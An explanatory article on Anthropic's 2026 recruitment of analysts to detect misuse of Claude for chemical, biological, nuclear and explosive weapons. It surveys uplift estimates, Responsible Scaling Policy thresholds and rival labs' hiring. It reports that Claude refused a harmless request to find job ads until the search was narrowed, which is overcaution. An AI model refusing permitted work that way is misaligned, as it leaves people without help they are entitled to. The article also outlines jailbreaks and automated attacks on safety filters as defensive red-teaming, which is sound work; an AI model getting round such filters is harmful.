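# Anthropic's 2026 recruitment of analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons risk

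## AI misuse for weapons, and how Anthropic tries to prevent it

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, advertised for analysts to stop people from using Claude to make nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, or explosives. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), these jobs were among 32 openings for work on preventing misuse, including fraud and cybercrime.

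Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are usually abbreviated as CBRN, or CBRNE when explosives are included. Chemical weapons injure by poisoning. Biological weapons use a disease-causing organism or virus, or a toxin that an organism makes. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, whereas a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms. An AI model can supply information but not materials, so how much it could help an attacker depends on how far the attacker is held back by a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more than nuclear or radiological work, where access to material is the main obstacle. The report gives biological weapons priority because a pathogen can cause a pandemic. A chemical catastrophe of similar size would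 probably take many smaller attacks, and the early ones would give some warning. Materials have also become less of an obstacle in biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites cheaper made-to-order DNA and standardised laboratory kits.

Much of the relevant biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or research can serve a beneficial purpose or a weapon. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A question about growing a virus can therefore come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who has learned to write like a vaccine researcher, and the wording alone may not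 show which.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means, usually an internet search. A model that only repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the subject is alarming. Anthropic expects capable models to provide more, because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and a website cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong halfway. Researchers often express uplift as a ratio between the scores of people with and without the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz is not very worried by modest ratios such as 1.4, since AI will speed up nearly all mental work. Mowshowitz worries more about a model that lets people do what they previously could not do at all.

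### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic assesses two dangers separately in its risk reports. In the first, an individual or small group with modest resources reproduces a known chemical or biological agent, with AI raising novices towards the level of experts. In the second, a better-funded team that already includes experts designs a new agent. The AI would do the work of world-class specialists, proposing hypotheses and designs and helping to refine them. Far more people could attempt the first, but the second could do more damage, and much less is known about it.

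Anthropic assumes that, for known weapons, a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and much of its defence follows from that assumption. The company is less concerned about a trick that extracts one good answer than about a "universal jailbreak", which works on every question in the field without making the answers worse. It concedes in its February report that it has no confident view on whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Mowshowitz thinks a single exchange could matter a lot, because a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one step.

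The August 2026 report, as relayed by Mowshowitz, gives rough probabilities for new weapons. Each potential actor has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each success a 5–20% chance of leading to use within a decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. Mowshowitz cites an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors. Mowshowitz considers the probabilities of an attempt and of use too low, the latter because pathogens can also escape by accident. Anthropic lends some support to the first objection by citing evidence that secret state programmes already exist. However, running a weapons programme is a smaller step than trying to build something much worse than COVID-19, so the two positions differ less than they appear to.

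Mowshowitz also doubts the dividing line. Anthropic assumes that AI adds little for a well-resourced group making a known weapon, because such a group could do so without AI. Mowshowitz replies that making the job much easier would still matter.

### From a request to an account ban

The first obstacle to misuse is Claude's training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as one for help with a step in producing a dangerous pathogen. Claude's decision to refuse is based only on the conversation, and the user controls half of that. Prompts that get around a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks, and Anthropic acknowledges that many widely known ones defeat the refusals of most current AI models.

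Anthropic backs up Claude's refusals with a classifier, a separate automatic filter that scores conversations for dangerous content and can block or flag them. The classifier checks both the user's words and Claude's answer as Claude produces it, so if a cover story persuades Claude to answer, the classifier still scores the answer. Anthropic writes rules for what the classifier should block and allow, generates training examples from those rules, and retrains the classifier when the rules change.

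When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch, the filter caught almost every biology question. Anthropic narrowed it on 7 August 2026, which cut the number of requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter still catches questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

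Anthropic exempts some customers from the filter. In February it listed a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users, and US government staff with Secret or Top Secret clearance. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to some of its models with looser biological safeguards. To prevent misuse by exempt users, Anthropic must rely on vetting them beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

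A real-time classifier must be fast and inexpensive to run, but a later review of stored conversations can be slower and can include what a user asked last week. In a design Anthropic described in October 2024, a small model would skim the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. If novices really need months of help, later review should reveal the pattern in a series of questions that are harmless individually. However, in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring under its stronger safeguards because the results had not been actionable enough to justify the priority. The review of conversations did not necessarily stop, since that monitoring was originally meant mainly to find jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said in 2025 that its Safeguards team watches all models for misuse. Review also depends on keeping the conversations,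 and in May 2026 Anthropic announced a major project to improve, for safety reasons, how it retains data from certain future models.

When automatic review flags a conversation, an enforcement analyst reads it and decides whether the user broke the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with Claude. The analyst also improves the detection process. Someone who has worked in the field can judge whether a series of questions makes sense as the research the user claims to be doing. That judgment is hard to write as a rule for a filter. Axios reports that the jobs call for real-world expertise and the ability to think like someone evading detection.

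An analyst can decide that a conversation breaks the rules without knowing who wrote it. Threat intelligence teams carry out longer investigations into the people behind a pattern of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators start with information from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They reconstruct what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, establish who it was. They then ban the accounts, pass their findings to the people who maintain the classifiers, and sometimes inform governments. Informing governments may matter most in a serious case, because a ban only cuts off access to Claude and the same person can turn to another company's model.

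Anthropic wants to automate part of this work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, beginning with cyber attacks. The company has already automated some red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Since May 2025 it has paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biological filters. In October 2026 it reported that it had tested an automated attacker on eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months. Such a tool helps Anthropic find weaknesses first, but an outsider with a comparable one would presumably also be quick.

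### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy, sets how strong these layers must be for a given model according to the model's dangerous capabilities. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of precautions for a level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next package in place in time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

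That version was in force in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time. It did so as a precaution. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education build a weapon, partly because participants in a planning trial had done much better with the model than with the internet alone, but it had not established that the model could provide such help. ASL-3 brought in the real-time classifiers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter. Anthropic considers this security sufficient against most attackers, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from that claim. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, stayed at ASL-2.

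Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the Axios article. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while others with weaker protections continue. The remaining promises to delay development apply to models that could automate AI research, and depend on what competitors are doing. Crossing a weapons threshold does not trigger them, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

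The policy has two weapons thresholds, which follow the division between known and new weapons:

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gains** | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| **What the model can do** | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Replace the scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
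| **What Anthropic plans** | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Extend such protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on early detection |

The wording on new weapons dates from May 2026. Earlier that year, the test was whether a model could significantly help such teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to substitute for a leading specialist. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

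Anthropic's position on the lower threshold has become firmer since 2025. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 models, which then included Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, "potentially" met the threshold. By August, according to the investor service Webull's summary of the second risk report, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed it, but maintained that they had not reached the higher one. It wrote that month that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic still rates the remaining biological risk as low but not negligible, a judgement that depends heavily on the filters and the people behind them.

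Neither threshold mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. The RSP was once broader. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN development by moderately resourced state programmes, and the safeguards of May 2025 were labelled CBRN, although the testing centred on biology. Anthropic now assesses nuclear and radiological threats under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, this framework covers all four CBRN categories and is meant to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The Usage Policy forbids CBRN misuse regardless of what the RSP covers, and Anthropic works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. An analyst for radiological and nuclear harms would therefore enforce the Usage Policy in an area where the RSP sets no threshold.

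Neither the RSP's thresholds nor the Transparency Hub's list of threats under the compliance framework includes explosives. Anthropic's investigators still deal with related cases, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons development and biological misuse among its seven areas of harm.

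## The July 2026 job advertisements

Axios did not list all 32 openings in its article of 15 July 2026, but copies of the advertisements on job boards show that Anthropic was recruiting for at least nine enforcement analyst posts that month. Three of the posts concerned weapons: one covered radiological and nuclear harms, one chemicals and explosives, and one biology. The other six covered cyber attacks, fraud and scams, child safety, "integrity and authenticity", access controls and identity, and people who return under a new account after a ban.

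According to its job board, Anthropic published *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) on the evening of 10 July, within 40 minutes of the matching advertisements for *Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) and *Child Safety* (2026). *Access Controls & Identity* (2026) followed on 13 July. Anthropic advertised the weapons jobs in the same few days, so the whole set looks like a single recruitment drive covering many kinds of misuse.

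Anthropic advertised weapons-related jobs besides those for analysts. In an advertisement that one job board last published on the day of the Axios article, Anthropic (2026) sought biological scientists to design systems that detect harmful behaviour and prevent misuse by sophisticated attackers. It also wanted a manager for its investigations into weapons. The earliest known date for the manager's advertisement is 21 July, so that job may not have been among the 32 that Axios reported. The job board Fast AI Jobs counted 408 open roles at Anthropic in mid-July, so the 32 would be about 8% of the total.

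Some later summaries made the news sound more definite than it was. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes Anthropic as "hiring 32" specialists. However, a company can leave an opening unfilled, withdraw it, or hire several people through one advertisement.

### The four weapons jobs

Anthropic's three analyst advertisements, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), *Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) and *Bio Harms*, share most of their wording. *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026) advertises a more senior job in threat intelligence.

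| | Radiological and nuclear analyst | Chemical and explosives analyst | Biological analyst | Threat intelligence manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Judge conversations, investigate suspected violations, run and automate monitoring for nuclear and radiological harms | Judge conversations, investigate suspected violations, run and automate monitoring for chemical and explosives harms | Judge conversations, investigate suspected violations, run and automate monitoring for biological harms, and watch for related CBRNE threats | Build and lead a team of investigators, lead major cases personally, improve detection, brief governments |
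| **Required** | Physics or nuclear degree and/or relevant work experience; experience of enforcing rules on a large platform; emotional resilience | Chemistry degree and/or relevant work experience; experience of enforcing rules on a large platform | Biology-related degree and/or relevant work experience; experience of enforcing rules on a large platform | Deep expertise in a CBRNE field; experience of leading investigators or analysts and of profiling attackers; hands-on experience with language models |
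| **Preferred** | Expertise in nuclear defence, security, non-proliferation or threat intelligence; knowledge of international nuclear inspections; data analysis | Expertise in chemical or explosives defence, security, non-proliferation or threat intelligence; knowledge of the Chemical Weapons Convention; data analysis | Expertise in biodefence, biosecurity, non-proliferation or threat intelligence; knowledge of the rules on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens; data analysis | Master's degree or PhD; experience of countering weapons of mass destruction in intelligence or defence; active Top Secret clearance |
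| **Annual salary** | $245,000–$285,000 | $245,000–$285,000 | $245,000–$285,000 | $375,000–$455,000 |

According to the advertisements, the analysts "read real model interactions" and quickly decide whether someone is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. They sort cases by urgency, investigate the suspicious ones, document the evidence and pass the most serious cases to others. They also tell the people who write Anthropic's Usage Policy where its rules have gaps, and work with engineers on the detection models. The company also expects them to design automated systems that can handle more cases than a person could read.

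In each advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who can make "defensible decisions under time pressure". A user with bad intentions may keep getting help while the analyst deliberates, but a hasty decision could cut off a vaccine researcher or a nuclear engineer doing legitimate work. The analysts share on-call duty with the policy staff, and Anthropic warns that they may see violent, sexual or disturbing material.

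The duties listed for the three jobs mostly concern what users do with models that are already available. The closest duty to pre-release testing is contributing to risk-assessment frameworks. Anthropic's spokesperson, however, told Axios that the company regularly hires experts to "stress-test our systems" and strengthen its defences before it releases a model. That is a fair description of red-teaming, but it fits these jobs poorly.

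Axios wrote that the jobs require more than back-end coding. In another simplification, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reduced this to "The work is not coding." An analyst may never write software for Claude itself, but Anthropic requires experience using AI tools to build data dashboards and prefers candidates who know SQL, a language for querying databases. The job therefore includes technical work as well as reading conversations and giving expert opinions.

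### Enforcement experience before weapons expertise

The analyst jobs only partly require the real-world expertise that Axios mentioned. All three analyst advertisements ask for a degree in the relevant science, relevant professional experience, or both. But the science need not involve weapons, and Anthropic lists expertise in weapons defence, security or non-proliferation only as a preferred qualification. It does require experience in content moderation, policy enforcement or "Trust & Safety", the technology industry's name for work against abuse on online platforms. A former chemical weapons inspector without such experience would therefore not meet the minimum requirements, which a chemist who had spent several years moderating a social network could meet. Anthropic does encourage people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications.

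Anthropic made a different choice for computer security, requiring both knowledge of offensive techniques, malware or software vulnerabilities and experience of content review or enforcement. Many more people may have both hacked systems and enforced platform rules than have both studied nerve agents and enforced such rules. The cyber analyst's salary is $285,000 to $330,000, starting where the weapons analysts' range ends. The listed duties are narrower, centred on reviewing flagged content and accounts, and do not include designing automated systems. The higher pay probably reflects competition for security specialists rather than a view that cyber attacks are worse than biological ones.

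A division of labour would also explain the emphasis on enforcement. Anthropic requires weapons expertise for other posts. In September it advertised for someone to write the rules on conventional weapons, from firearms to autonomous systems that select their own targets. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) requires "deep, applied expertise in weapons systems" and lists experience on a technology platform as a preference, the reverse of the requirements for the analysts. The salary range is the same as theirs. If specialists write the rules and investigate the hardest cases, an analyst mainly needs to apply the rules consistently and know when to ask for help.

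The arrangement's weak point is that an analyst must first recognise that a case is hard. An analyst with a chemistry degree might not pass on a question that looks routine but would alarm someone who has worked on chemical defence. A specialist without enforcement experience could make the opposite mistake and treat every dual-use question as a weapons risk. Anthropic presumably hopes to find people with both backgrounds, as described in the preferred qualifications. These include an understanding of where the real-world risk lies, such as what attackers want and how they might acquire materials.

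The requirements also fit a wider change in the company's recruitment. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular field. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff were building tools to monitor the output instead. The weapons analysts would similarly have too many conversations to read and would use dashboards to help them choose. However, the study covers the company as a whole and does not show why the Safeguards team wrote these requirements.

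### An "emerging function"

The threat intelligence manager would run a team that detects, investigates and disrupts attempts to use Claude for CBRNE or "advanced or novel" weapons. In the advertisement, Anthropic describes the existing work as a "promising start" and an "emerging function" that the manager should turn into a rigorous programme. The admission is notable because Anthropic has warned about biological weapons for years and calls weapons-related misuse the most severe category it handles.

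Anthropic wants the manager to hire investigators with expertise in weapons and counterproliferation, which means stopping the spread of weapons. It also wants detection to move from "broad harm screens" to signals designed for CBRN threats. Its real-time classifiers had already targeted such weapons since May 2025, so the passage seems to refer to the methods that investigators use to find suspicious users. A broad screen might find someone who openly asks for a weapon but miss someone who spreads the request across several weeks of questions.

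The manager would personally lead the cases that require scientific judgement to tell whether a user is curious, doing legitimate research or trying to develop a weapon. This role requires expertise in biosecurity, chemical defence, non-proliferation or a related field. The manager would also brief government agencies and make enforcement decisions with the policy and enforcement teams. The job title includes nuclear weapons, but the areas in which Anthropic wants investigators are "biological, chemical, and weapons-development". This is consistent with the company's view that AI can help an attacker most in biology and chemistry.

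The manager's salary starts $90,000 above the top of the analysts' range. It is also the only one of the four salaries that comes close to the "mid-six-figure salaries" The Next Web reported, a phrase that normally suggests about half a million dollars. Later, the same article correctly puts the pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. The weapons analysts earn no more than most of their colleagues. On the job board Hotfix, the posts listed beside Anthropic's nuclear advertisement include analysts for fraud, ban evasion and child safety, all with the same range of $245,000 to $285,000.

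### Earlier jobs of the same kind

The July advertisements may not have expanded Anthropic's work on weapons risk, because the company had already been recruiting for it for at least 17 months. Anthropic's *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms* (2025) appeared on 7 February 2025, three months before the company first applied its ASL-3 protections. The duties were close to those of 2026: enforcing the Usage Policy, investigating possible violations, looking for new patterns and handling urgent cases. The analyst would also watch for chemical and nuclear threats as well as biological ones.

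In 2025 Anthropic looked for postgraduate training or research experience in biology or chemistry, and listed experience or interest in content moderation as an optional strength. In 2026 it required enforcement experience and accepted an undergraduate degree or relevant work experience as the scientific qualification. The 2026 analysts would also design automated enforcement themselves, while the 2025 analyst was to "assist in developing" methods of detection. The salary range narrowed from $170,000–$325,000 to $245,000–$285,000, which raised the midpoint by $17,500.

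Anthropic's introduction of ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025 may explain part of this change. Before then, an analyst with a research background could help work out what dangerous use looked like. Once automatic systems were flagging conversations continuously, Anthropic needed people who knew how to manage a large flow of cases. The advertisements do not give a reason for the change, so this is only one possible explanation.

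In July 2026 Anthropic advertised two jobs for specialists to build the detection systems, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* and *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*. The nuclear job offered $315,000 to $340,000 and required both deep nuclear expertise and the ability to do machine learning research. The work included building classifiers that distinguish civilian nuclear programmes from weapons development, and testing how much a model could help someone develop a weapon. Some tasks went well beyond preventing misuse of a chatbot, such as training models to detect nuclear material from sensor data. Both jobs were in an existing Safeguards team called Dangerous Asymmetric Harms, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) threats and worked with government laboratories.

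Anthropic next advertised for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*. It had opened the post by mid-August 2025, and one job board listed it in September with a salary of $230,000 to $355,000. The investigator would search large data sets for suspicious users, trace their behaviour, write intelligence reports and share findings with governments. Anthropic wanted candidates with deep knowledge of biological threats and said the main focus would be biological and chemical harms.

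Anthropic then advertised a very similar job, *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, which was open in January 2026. Job boards carry further copies dated 7 March and 3 June. Anthropic may have struggled to find anyone suitable, or it may have been hiring several people through the same advertisement, but job boards can also give an old advertisement a new date. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that in March Anthropic was also looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives.

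The July jobs were therefore part of an existing effort. In another advertisement from that month, for a biotechnology policy job, Anthropic refers to its "CBRNE Safeguards team" as an established group. The degree of specialisation seems to be new. In February 2025 Anthropic wanted one analyst to work mainly on biology and monitor chemical and nuclear threats, but by July 2026 it wanted separate analysts for nuclear materials, for chemicals and explosives, and for biology, as well as a manager dedicated to weapons investigations. The teams probably grew, but it is impossible to say how much without staff numbers, because some of the advertisements could have been to replace people who had left.

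### Dates and appointments

Job boards often show the date they copied an advertisement rather than the date the employer published it, which has caused some confusion about when Anthropic advertised the biological post. In October, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board labelled the post "2 months ago", which points to August, but an undated copy of that page could suggest that the job was open well before July. Another site labelled it four days old on 14 July, which points to 10 July. One board dates the nuclear advertisement 12 July, while the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed it as three days old in August.

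The same site offers the best clues about whether anyone was hired. On 3 September it still listed the nuclear analyst and manager jobs, along with a new one, *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Cyber Harms*. The manager job was still listed on 8 October and the biological analyst job on 12 October. These listings suggest the jobs remained open for about three months, but a job board may be slow to remove advertisements, and Anthropic could have hired one person and kept looking for more. None of the listings confirms that anyone was hired for any of the four weapons jobs.

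The person hired for the new cyber post would manage both analysts and contractors, so Anthropic's own analysts may not be the only people who review conversations. The weapons advertisements do not mention contractors.

### Blunt titles and the charge of alarmism

Anthropic put "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" in a job title, which few companies do. Its spokesperson told Axios that naming the exact harm in titles and descriptions is necessary to attract the right candidates. This is reasonable, since a health physicist searching for work would probably pass over "Enforcement Analyst" but might stop at a title that included "Nuclear". Anthropic had already used "Bio Harms" in the title of the February 2025 post.

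The titles nevertheless reinforced an old complaint about Anthropic. Axios wrote that the company is criticized more than any other AI lab for being "too doomsday", and The Next Web reported that critics call it the industry's biggest doomsayer. Both outlets mentioned a January essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who named biological attacks as the scenario that worried him most. His argument is more measured than "doomsayer" suggests. He thinks an immediate attack is unlikely once one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk, over a few years and across millions of people, of a major attack that could kill millions.

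Those two beliefs are compatible, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten million people could carry out an attack, and each had a one in 100 million chance of trying in any year. The chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% in the first year and about 40% over five years. The result depends entirely on the two starting numbers. A critic who thinks far fewer people could carry out an attack, even with AI, will reach a much lower figure.

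Axios and The Next Web both answered the charge by pointing out that Anthropic is spending money on the dangers it describes. OpenAI was also recruiting a specialist in biological and chemical risks at the time, so Anthropic was not alone in taking them seriously. The spending is some evidence of sincerity. So are the unglamorous posts in the same batch, because a company that only wanted alarming headlines would have had little reason to advertise for an analyst of access controls. But the salaries are no evidence of how much AI models help people make weapons, so Anthropic could be sincere and still be wrong about the size of the danger.

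The total pay is also small compared with Anthropic's funding. One analyst of each kind and the manager would together earn between $1.1 million and $1.3 million a year. If all 32 jobs paid the weapons analysts' rate, the total would be between $7.8 million and $9.1 million a year, less than 0.01% of the $132 billion that Fast AI Jobs says Anthropic has raised from investors. Anthropic's other spending on safety is certainly much larger, and the company told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety.

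Some critics think even that is too few. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and compared investment in their jobs to a rounding error beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about doomsaying, and the July advertisements do less to address it. Four more employees would barely change the proportions Olson describes, though they could make a real difference to a weapons investigation team that Anthropic itself considered at an early stage.

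## The March 2026 weapons-expert posts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, the BBC and other outlets reported on Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. OpenAI was also looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at the time. Konrad (2026) had already written about Anthropic's search on 21 January in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, along with a more senior OpenAI post for a research lead on chemical and biological risk. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) dated Anthropic's LinkedIn advertisement to about a week before 18 March, so the company had probably posted it again. Another copy is dated 28 April, and no source confirms that Anthropic filled the post.

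Other news probably drew more attention to the story. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the US Defense Department over military uses of Claude. Sim wrote in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns* that the war had intensified concerns about AI and weapons, and that the job seemed to be attracting relatively few candidates on LinkedIn.

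### Writing rules for dangerous chemistry

The policy manager would do much of the preparation an enforcement analyst needs to judge a conversation. One duty in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) is to write threat models, which describe how an attacker might get from raw ingredients to a usable weapon. A good threat model also identifies where people tend to get stuck, because that is where an AI model would help them most.

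The manager would also design tests of what Claude knows about chemical weapons and explosives. Testers use threat models to decide which questions matter, because an AI model could answer every question on an ordinary chemistry exam and still be little use to an attacker. The manager would then turn the findings into "actionable safety requirements" and work with engineers on the systems that detect violations.

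Rules can also be too broad. When Konrad asked Claude to help find similar job advertisements at other AI companies, Claude refused until Konrad narrowed the search. Job advertisements don't explain how to build weapons, so Claude was presumably reacting to the subject alone.

An analyst applies the rules to particular users. The manager might decide, for example, that Claude may explain how a toxic industrial chemical injures workers but not how to produce it in secret. The analyst would then have to decide whether someone who has asked about those injuries forty times is a safety officer. The two jobs would overlap, because the manager would also review conversations and respond to urgent cases. This helps, because someone who never reads real conversations could easily write rules that fail in practice.

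Anthropic looked for a PhD focused on chemical weapons or explosives, at least five to eight years in defence against them, and knowledge of how explosives can spread radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". This was a very different background from the one it later required of analysts, and it did not include experience of enforcing rules on an online platform. Anthropic listed the academic or professional experience under "You May Be a Good Fit If You" and set the minimum education at a bachelor's degree or equivalent, though Sim and Cyber Daily both presented that experience as a requirement. The salary range, $245,000 to $285,000, is the same as the analysts'. The spokesperson's remark to Axios in July about experts who stress-test systems before release describes this job well but fits the analyst jobs poorly.

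### OpenAI's researcher

OpenAI's vacancy, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, was for research engineers with experience in machine learning or another technical field relevant to AI risk, and a "robust red-teaming mindset". It did not ask for a background in chemistry, biology or weapons. However, the job sounded like Anthropic's, and the press mostly treated the two as the same. Cyber Daily reported in its headline that both companies were looking for chemical weapons experts with five years' experience, and Semafor wrote that major AI firms were hiring explosives experts.

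The researcher would be responsible for the scientific validity of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, which cover cyber attacks as well as CBRN weapons. The work includes assembling the questions, deciding how to mark the answers, and advising on what score should count as dangerous. It also includes maintaining old tests, because a test is of little use once every new model gets full marks, and a software change can break one without anybody noticing. The results go into reports that OpenAI's leaders use when deciding whether to launch a model.

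OpenAI's post is on its Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities and tries to make safeguards keep pace with them. The team also maintains the company's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Because the work may involve technical data subject to US export controls, OpenAI accepted only US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Anthropic was willing to sponsor a visa for its policy manager.

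Reports differ on the pay for OpenAI's post. In March, Cyber Daily and The Jerusalem Post gave an upper figure of $455,000. In July, Axios reported a range of $295,000 to $445,000, which matches a summary of OpenAI's advertisement on the job board ScoutJobs. An undated copy of the advertisement with the full list of duties gives $310,000 to $460,000. OpenAI may have revised the range more than once, or someone may have mistyped $445,000 as $455,000 in March and others repeated the error.

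Even on the March figures, the top of OpenAI's salary range was only about 60% higher than the top of Anthropic's, though Cyber Daily wrote that the OpenAI job paid almost double. That comparison was also between a machine learning engineer at OpenAI and a policy specialist at Anthropic. OpenAI's closest equivalent to the Anthropic job is its *Model Policy Manager* post, which involves writing the rules on how models handle chemical and biological questions. The midpoint of that post's salary range is $251,000, slightly below Anthropic's $265,000.

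OpenAI also divides the work more finely. It has advertised for a threat modeller (*Threat Modeler, Preparedness*) and for someone to lead attacks on its own biological safeguards (*Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*). The red-teaming specialist would also run the programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. OpenAI was therefore recruiting weapons experts, though not through the advertisement that made the news. The red-teaming job requires deep CBRN expertise, and OpenAI prefers candidates with at least eight years of technical experience.

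### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has sought someone even more specialised than Anthropic's policy manager. For a role advertised as *Chemist*, it asks for a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry, postdoctoral experience and a thorough knowledge of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. The chemist would test models as an attacker might, checking whether they give usable help with chemical warfare agents, and the results would directly influence whether Google DeepMind releases a model. Candidates from national security jobs can offer classified or internal reports in place of published papers. The contract lasts only 12 months.

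Google DeepMind has also advertised a London post, *Threat Modeler Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives*. According to Konrad, it was looking for a biosecurity researcher more than a year before January 2026, which would be slightly before Anthropic advertised for a biological analyst in February 2025.

Neither Meta nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have advertised a post specifically for a weapons expert. Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* post, from May 2026, includes testing for chemical and biological risks, but Meta requires machine learning experience and only prefers a CBRN background. Candidates for xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* may choose from four areas, including preventing chemical or biological misuse, and xAI does not ask for chemical or biological knowledge. Both companies could still get weapons expertise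 from consultants or from employees hired for other jobs.

| Post | Weapons-related background | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy manager | PhD and at least 5–8 years in chemical weapons or explosives defence sought | $245,000–$285,000 |
| OpenAI, researcher | None | $310,000–$460,000 in one copy, $295,000–$445,000 in another |
| OpenAI, model policy manager | Strong expertise in chemistry, biology, biosecurity or a related field sought | $207,000–$295,000 |
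| OpenAI, red-teaming specialist | At least 8 years of technical CBRN experience sought | $158,400–$320,000 |
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Chemistry PhD and knowledge of chemical defence required | $166,000–$244,000 |
| Meta, research engineer | CBRN background preferred | $154,000–$217,000 |
| xAI, safety staff | None | $180,000–$440,000 |

### Is the work itself safe?

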